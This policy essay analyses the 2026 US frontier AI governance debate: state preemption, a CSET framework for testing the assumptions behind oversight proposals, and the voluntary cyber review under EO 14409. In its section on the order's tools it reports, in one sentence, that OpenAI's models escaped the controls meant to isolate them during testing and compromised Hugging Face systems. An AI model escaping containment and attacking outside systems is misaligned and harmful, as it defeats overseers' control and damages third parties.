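Positions did shift. The preemption in Obernolte and Trahan's June draft would last three years, compared with ten for the House moratorium, and cover only state laws on AI development, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). In October Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, had her own frontier AI framework. The House also passed the Kids Internet and Digital Safety Act, according to CSET's *Jessica Ji* page, which supports the authors' view that child safety was the easiest subject to make progress on. But the pressure before the midterms did not produce a general AI law.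 Trump acted on frontier AI through his June executive order without waiting for Congress.

Democratic gains in the midterms have changed the bargaining. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) writes for the libertarian Cato Institute that members of the new Congress want heavy regulation but a bill must survive Trump's veto. He sees an opening for a light-touch compromise. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to continue but thinks a federal standard is possible. In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, Keith (2026) was still reporting competing views on 2 December from a Utah lawmaker, an industry representative and a privacy advocate.

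The authors' last prediction remains untested. They expected that if Congress enacted preemption, some states would challenge it in court and others would stop enforcing some or all of their AI laws.

### The case for a single national rule

Supporters of preemption worry most about conflicting state rules. Frazier and Thierer (2025), in *1,000 AI Bills*, counted a thousand AI bills introduced in just over four months of 2025. Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, argues from experience with other digital technologies that a patchwork of state laws is costly, confusing and self-defeating, and that a federal AI law must therefore preempt them.

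The count of bills overstates the problem, since most bills never become law and two laws can differ without conflicting. A company can often follow the stricter one everywhere. The three frontier laws are similar enough that a developer could probably reuse much of its paperwork. Still, differences in definitions and deadlines take lawyers' time even when the laws have the same aims. Narayanan and her co-authors reply that Congress has not passed a single rule to replace the patchwork of state laws, and that the White House may not want it to. This is a strong argument against a moratorium, but it is weak against a bill like Cantwell's if that bill sets real federal duties and preempts state laws on the same subject.

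Compliance costs are a related concern, especially for small companies that can't spread legal fees over many customers. In *Expert Perspectives on 10-Year Moratorium on Enforcement of US State AI Laws*, Thierer, a fellow at the R Street Institute, warns of damage to new businesses, competition and investment. He adds that states could still pass technology-neutral rules under a moratorium. The Reason Foundation likewise wants governments to enforce existing law and stop singling out AI.

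Narayanan and her co-authors argued the opposite in The Hill, saying that the ban itself would hurt innovation. In a later op-ed for Newsweek, Narayanan and her CSET colleague Matthias Oschinski challenged the framing of AI policy as a choice between innovation and regulation, according to CSET. Her most concrete examples, from her Defense One remarks, are state programmes that train workers and give small businesses computing power. They are a good argument against cutting a state's federal grants but a weaker one against the moratorium, which targeted laws that restrict AI and would probably have left such programmes alone.

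CSET's 2023 example of software that uses health spending as a proxy for need is a better answer to the Reason Foundation. A patient whom the software wrongly ranks as healthy may never learn of the error, and so has little chance to sue under existing law. Colorado's yearly assessments could find such an error before anyone complains. Neither side has produced much evidence on whether the assessments would find enough errors to justify their cost.

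The remaining argument concerns interstate commerce. A developer usually sells the same model in every state, so a strict rule in California can affect what people in Texas get, although Texans have no vote there. This is a good reason for Congress to legislate, but it is less useful to the Justice Department's task force because the Supreme Court has been reluctant to strike down state laws merely for their effects elsewhere. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Court let California ban the sale of pork from closely confined pigs, even though farmers in other states raised nearly all of them.

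The March 2026 analysis does not address the interstate argument, but case law gives some support to its forecast of constitutional challenges. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled that Congress can displace state rules by regulating private parties, but cannot simply order states not to pass a law. States could cite that ruling to challenge a moratorium with no federal rules attached. A statute that sets duties for AI companies would be much less vulnerable to that challenge.

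Opponents of preemption argue that AI is changing so fast that experiments by different states are worth more than uniformity, and that states already regulate many of the sectors where people use AI, from policing to education (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). This argument is most convincing for rules about how a school or police department uses AI, while the interstate argument is most convincing for rules about how developers build and test models. Obernolte and Trahan's draft roughly follows this division by targeting state laws on development. It could also suspend much of the three states' frontier legislation for three years, so its merits depend heavily on how well federal oversight of frontier models would work during that time.

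## How to judge proposals for overseeing frontier AI

*AI Governance at the Frontier* (2025) offers a method for identifying an oversight proposal's assumptions, the conditions that must be true for it to work. Narayanan is the first author of this CSET report, which she wrote with Jessica Ji, Vikram Venkatram and Ngor Luong. They want policymakers to use the method so that people who disagree about a proposal can see exactly where they disagree. They do not say which proposal is best.

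### From a proposal to its assumptions

The method starts with four guiding questions about any proposal:

- Why govern? (the goal, such as preventing catastrophes)
- What to govern? (the area, such as how companies test models)
- Who governs? (for example Congress, or the developers themselves)
- How to govern? (the tools, such as audits or licences)

The authors then check whether the answers fit together, using three further questions:

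1. Which risks are important, and who should have primary oversight of frontier AI?
2. Who has tasks under the proposal, and are they able to do them?
3. Would the proposed tools achieve the goal?

The answers to these three questions are the assumptions behind a proposal. For example, SB-1047, a California bill, would have required developers to hire outside auditors to check their compliance. That works only if there are enough competent auditors and they get enough access to the models. Research has found obstacles to a strong auditing industry, including badly scoped standards and auditors who lack independence. Legislators who like the bill can try to fix these specific problems, and opponents can cite them as a better objection than saying the bill is too burdensome.

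Narayanan and her co-authors applied the method to five proposals:

- *OpenAI's Approach to Frontier Risk* (October 2023) is the company's account of how it tests, monitors and decides whether to release its own models.
- *Zero Trust AI Governance* (August 2023), by the AI Now Institute and two other advocacy groups, would enforce existing consumer and competition law and make companies show that their systems comply with the rules.
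- *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by 24 scholars, proposes safety standards, reporting to regulators and, if necessary, licences.
- SB-1047 (2024) would have required safety protocols and audits for the largest models, with civil liability for careless developers, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.
- The *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (April 2024), by Senators Romney, Reed, Moran and King, would have a federal body license frontier models according to their chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

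### What the five proposals need

The table gives the main counts. Each count leaves out proposals that don't mention the condition, but their writers don't necessarily disagree with it.

| Condition | Proposals that depend on it |
| --- | --- |
| Risk management frameworks or standards | 5 |
| Information sharing between developers, users and government | 5 |
| Company disclosures about AI development | 5 |
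| Government staff able to do technical work | 4 |
| A working industry of outside auditors | 4 |
| Developers able to put general guidance into practice | 4 |
| Ways to secure compliance | 4 |
| Identifying frontier risks before they cause harm | 4 |
| Frameworks for reporting AI incidents | 3 |
| Effective protection against theft or leaks of models | 3 |
| Watermarks, tracing harms to AI, monitoring the use of computing power | 2 or 3 each |
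| Ability to shut a model down completely | 1 (SB-1047) |

People and institutions attract much more agreement than techniques do. Tools for watermarking content as AI-generated already exist, but researchers dispute how well the marks survive in practice. The other techniques in that row need monitoring systems or methods of finding root causes that nobody has fully developed for AI.

The proposals agree less than the top of the table suggests. OpenAI's proposal counts as depending on disclosures because the company planned to publish system cards, which explain how a system works, and to tell other laboratories about vulnerabilities. SB-1047 would have required developers to send their safety protocols and audit reports to the state's attorney general. A company could willingly make the disclosures OpenAI planned and still lobby against those in SB-1047. The paper warns about this kind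 of surface agreement. The scholars and the drafters of SB-1047 both wanted to prevent catastrophes, but only the scholars proposed licences, and only the California bill required reports about purchases and sales of computing power.

### Investing before choosing

Since nobody can predict how AI will develop, Narayanan and her co-authors advise policymakers to invest first in what several proposals need. All five proposals depend on information sharing, so research into good channels for it would help whichever one a government later adopts. The authors also warn that adopting several proposals at once could overload the auditors and other experts who appear in many of them, so a government may have to spread the work or bring in new people.

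This is good advice for things that are useful under almost any policy. Officials who can test a model competently would help in a licensing regime or a voluntary one, and would help a government decide whether to regulate at all. But building capacity isn't politically neutral, because someone who opposes licences may well oppose funding the office that would make them practical.

The counts also depend on the choice of cases. None of the five is a proposal to leave frontier AI to existing law, which some supporters of preemption favor, and adding one would probably reduce the agreement. The authors say that their cases don't represent whole sectors and include few views from outside the United States. They also left out the question of when to govern, because the proposals rarely discuss the order of steps. This omission matters because a state that requires audits before there are good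 auditors may get worthless audits, while the same requirement might work well three years later.

All five texts date from 2023 or 2024. The authors expect some assumptions to outlast the details of the proposals, and OpenAI's later documents partly support this. In 2023, OpenAI's proposal differed from the other four by leaving most oversight to industry and concentrating on managing risks at release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, starts with containing models during research. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the company asks governments to strengthen public bodies that evaluate models before release. OpenAI has moved closer to the other four on both points, while disclosure and risk frameworks remain part of the debate.

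California also passed a narrower frontier AI law, SB 53, in 2025, after the CSET report was drafted. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) argues that how the state implements the law will affect AI governance elsewhere in the country and abroad.

### What innovation is for

The 2025 report takes each proposal's goal as given. Narayanan addressed goals in her Newsweek op-ed with Matthias Oschinski, which appeared online on 20 April 2026, according to CSET's *Stop Asking Whether to Regulate AI* (2026), and in print in May. In *The Benefits of a Guiding Hand* (2026), Oschinski and Narayanan call innovation a means whose value depends on whether it raises living standards and whether workers share the gains.

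The op-ed's example is one language model with two uses. One company uses it to automate customer service, cuts jobs and passes the savings to shareholders. Another uses it to handle routine queries so that staff can concentrate on difficult ones. The conclusion, stated in the op-ed's subheading, is that well-designed governance shapes the direction of innovation without suppressing it.

Officials would have to predict which uses will benefit workers, which is difficult. A tool that lets each employee handle twice as many cases also lets the employer lay off half of them. Since both companies use the same model, a rule about how developers build models can't separate the good use from the bad one. The government would have to influence employers instead, perhaps through tax or labour law. The op-ed argues persuasively that speed is a poor goal by itself, but it doesn't follow that a government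 can pick the better direction.

Trump's objection is about speed. He said he did not want to do anything that would "get in the way of that lead" over China, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026). This is a stronger argument against delaying frontier models than against regulating how employers use them, the subject of the customer service example.

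### Putting the three questions to EO 14409

Trump signed EO 14409, his order on frontier models, seven months after the CSET report came out. The analysis below applies the report's questions to the order, so it is not by Narayanan or her co-authors.

Trump told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to set up two things, a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities and a voluntary review framework. Under the text from the White House, review has four steps:

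1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is building is a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides, after consulting other officials.
2. If it is, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days.
3. The developer then releases it to "trusted partners", whom it has chosen together with the government.
4. The developer releases it more widely when it chooses.

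The 30 days therefore come before the limited release to partners, and the public may have to wait longer. TechTarget reported that an earlier draft allowed 90 days. Early access for partners is meant to give defenders a head start. A power company, for instance, could use the model to find and fix flaws in its own software before criminals had anything as good.

**Risks and oversight.** EO 14409 defines covered models by their cyber capabilities alone. A model that was mediocre at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon would fall outside the review, though biological weapons were a central concern of the senators' framework. It is also unclear whether the order provides oversight as Narayanan and her co-authors define it, which includes enforcement against those who don't comply. The order lets the government test models but leaves the release decision with the company,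 and its section on frontier models doesn't authorise mandatory licensing.

**Capacity.** EO 14409 provides no new money. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found it unclear what resources the agencies would have for technical work such as developing the tests. It's also unclear what part CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, should play. NIST had earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after release. But in the order, Trump told the lead agencies only to consult NIST and did not mention CAISI. The NSA's deep expertise in hacking makes it a reasonable choice for judging cyber capabilities, but it would be a less obvious one if the review expanded to other risks.

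**Tools.** The scheme works only if all the important developers volunteer, 30 days is enough to find the dangers, and partners repair their systems before the public release. The order sets no minimum time for those repairs. It also focuses on the period around release, as OpenAI's 2023 proposal did, which may be too late. OpenAI has since described an internal cybersecurity test in which its models escaped the controls meant to isolate them and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Because this happened during testing, a review shortly before release might not have prevented it.

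### The reviews of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6

The government intervened in two releases in June 2026, before it had finished the voluntary framework. Anthropic took its new models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline days after unveiling them, to comply with a directive blocking their use by foreign nationals, according to WCCB Charlotte's *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*. The Commerce Department issued the directive. The government lifted its restrictions on Fable 5 on 30 June and Anthropic restored the model the next day, the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reports.

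The administration asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's strongest model at the time. On 26 June OpenAI released Sol to roughly 20 partners, each of which the government had approved by name, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI releases its most powerful AI model to just 20 partners* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that this was "not our preferred long term model", in a memo quoted in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI released Sol to the public on 9 July. It said the government had raised no objections, according to AInauten's *OpenAI launches new system the Trump administration initially put on a leash* (2026).

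These cases are evidence about the order's biggest assumption, that developers will volunteer. Developers probably will, but partly because refusing looks risky. The bar on mandatory licensing limits only what officials can do under one section of EO 14409. Officials keep their other powers, and every developer has now seen the Commerce Department use one against Anthropic. A legal commentary on Mondaq suggests that participation may be close to mandatory in practice. Conner (2026) goes further in *The Many Open Questions* and calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system.

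The withdrawal of Fable 5 is also relevant to SB-1047's assumption that developers can shut models down. A developer can evidently cut off access to a model that runs on servers it controls, but not to copies people have already downloaded. The assumption is therefore plausible for some frontier models and false for others.

It's harder to learn from the summer whether the government's testing was any good. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, a newsletter essay written while both models were restricted, complained that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get approval. It predicted that companies wouldn't get approval until there was some safety standard. Both models were on general release by 9 July, but outsiders can't tell whether officials had privately settled on a standard or approved the releases without one.

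TechCrunch's article on this lack of transparency covered both Sol and Fable, and Narayanan contributed to it. CSET doesn't quote her remarks in its notice, so the criticisms of secrecy here come from other people.

### Secrecy, voluntary review and how the process works now

The secrecy continued after the White House finalised the framework in August. Officials would not disclose who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). In October, Conner listed basic questions that were still open, including which models the framework covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. By 1 November, the White House cyber office had withheld all 30 of its records on the framework in a freedom-of-information lawsuit, citing national security among its reasons, according to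 *White House withholds AI testing framework records* (Reed, 2026).

There are good reasons to keep some of this confidential. If the government published its tests, developers could train models to do well on them, and attackers would learn which weaknesses worried officials. Reviewers may also see trade secrets and unfixed software flaws. The Congressional Research Service warns that federal systems holding sensitive details about models could attract hackers.

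But these reasons mostly apply to the tests and their results. Without revealing any test questions, the White House could publish the rules on which models are covered, how long each stage lasts and how a developer can contest a decision. EO 14409 requires a classified process only for the benchmarking. All five proposals in the CSET report depended on information sharing and disclosure. Unless the rules are published, researchers can't check whether the review has the staff, time or powers it needs.

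Secrecy may also favour large companies. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that open-source developers were mostly absent from the preview of the framework and that a coalition from left and right wants it published. According to Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, the White House planned to exempt lower-cost open models, which would spare many smaller developers the cost of a review. But a developer can't recall an open model once people have downloaded it, so a mistake about which models are harmless would be hard to correct.

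The case for voluntary review is that it can start without waiting for Congress and that agencies can change it as they learn. Companies may also be more open with officials who are helping them than with officials who can punish them. Victoria Espinel, head of the Business Software Alliance, an industry group, welcomed the order's phased approach because it prioritizes critical infrastructure and fixing vulnerabilities. But the Congressional Research Service points out that a voluntary scheme has gaps if a major developer declines to take part, if the criteria are too narrow or if the review is too short.

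Making tests mandatory would solve only one problem with voluntary testing, which is that companies can decline. OpenAI has proposed compulsory evaluation by CAISI before release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that under this plan, CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The requirement's effectiveness would therefore be limited by CAISI's staff and tools. This supports the CSET report's advice to build government capacity early, since voluntary and compulsory testing both depend on it.

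For now, review is voluntary and follows the unpublished framework. OpenAI submitted its Astra model for review before release. Astra was the first model the company placed at its "critical" level of cyber capability, which calls for stronger safeguards. In September Altman called the review a "productive process", according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). He had reason to be polite, since Astra was not yet out and the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, interviewed him at the same event. Still, his tone was much warmer than in June, when OpenAI said that government control over access should not become the long-term default.
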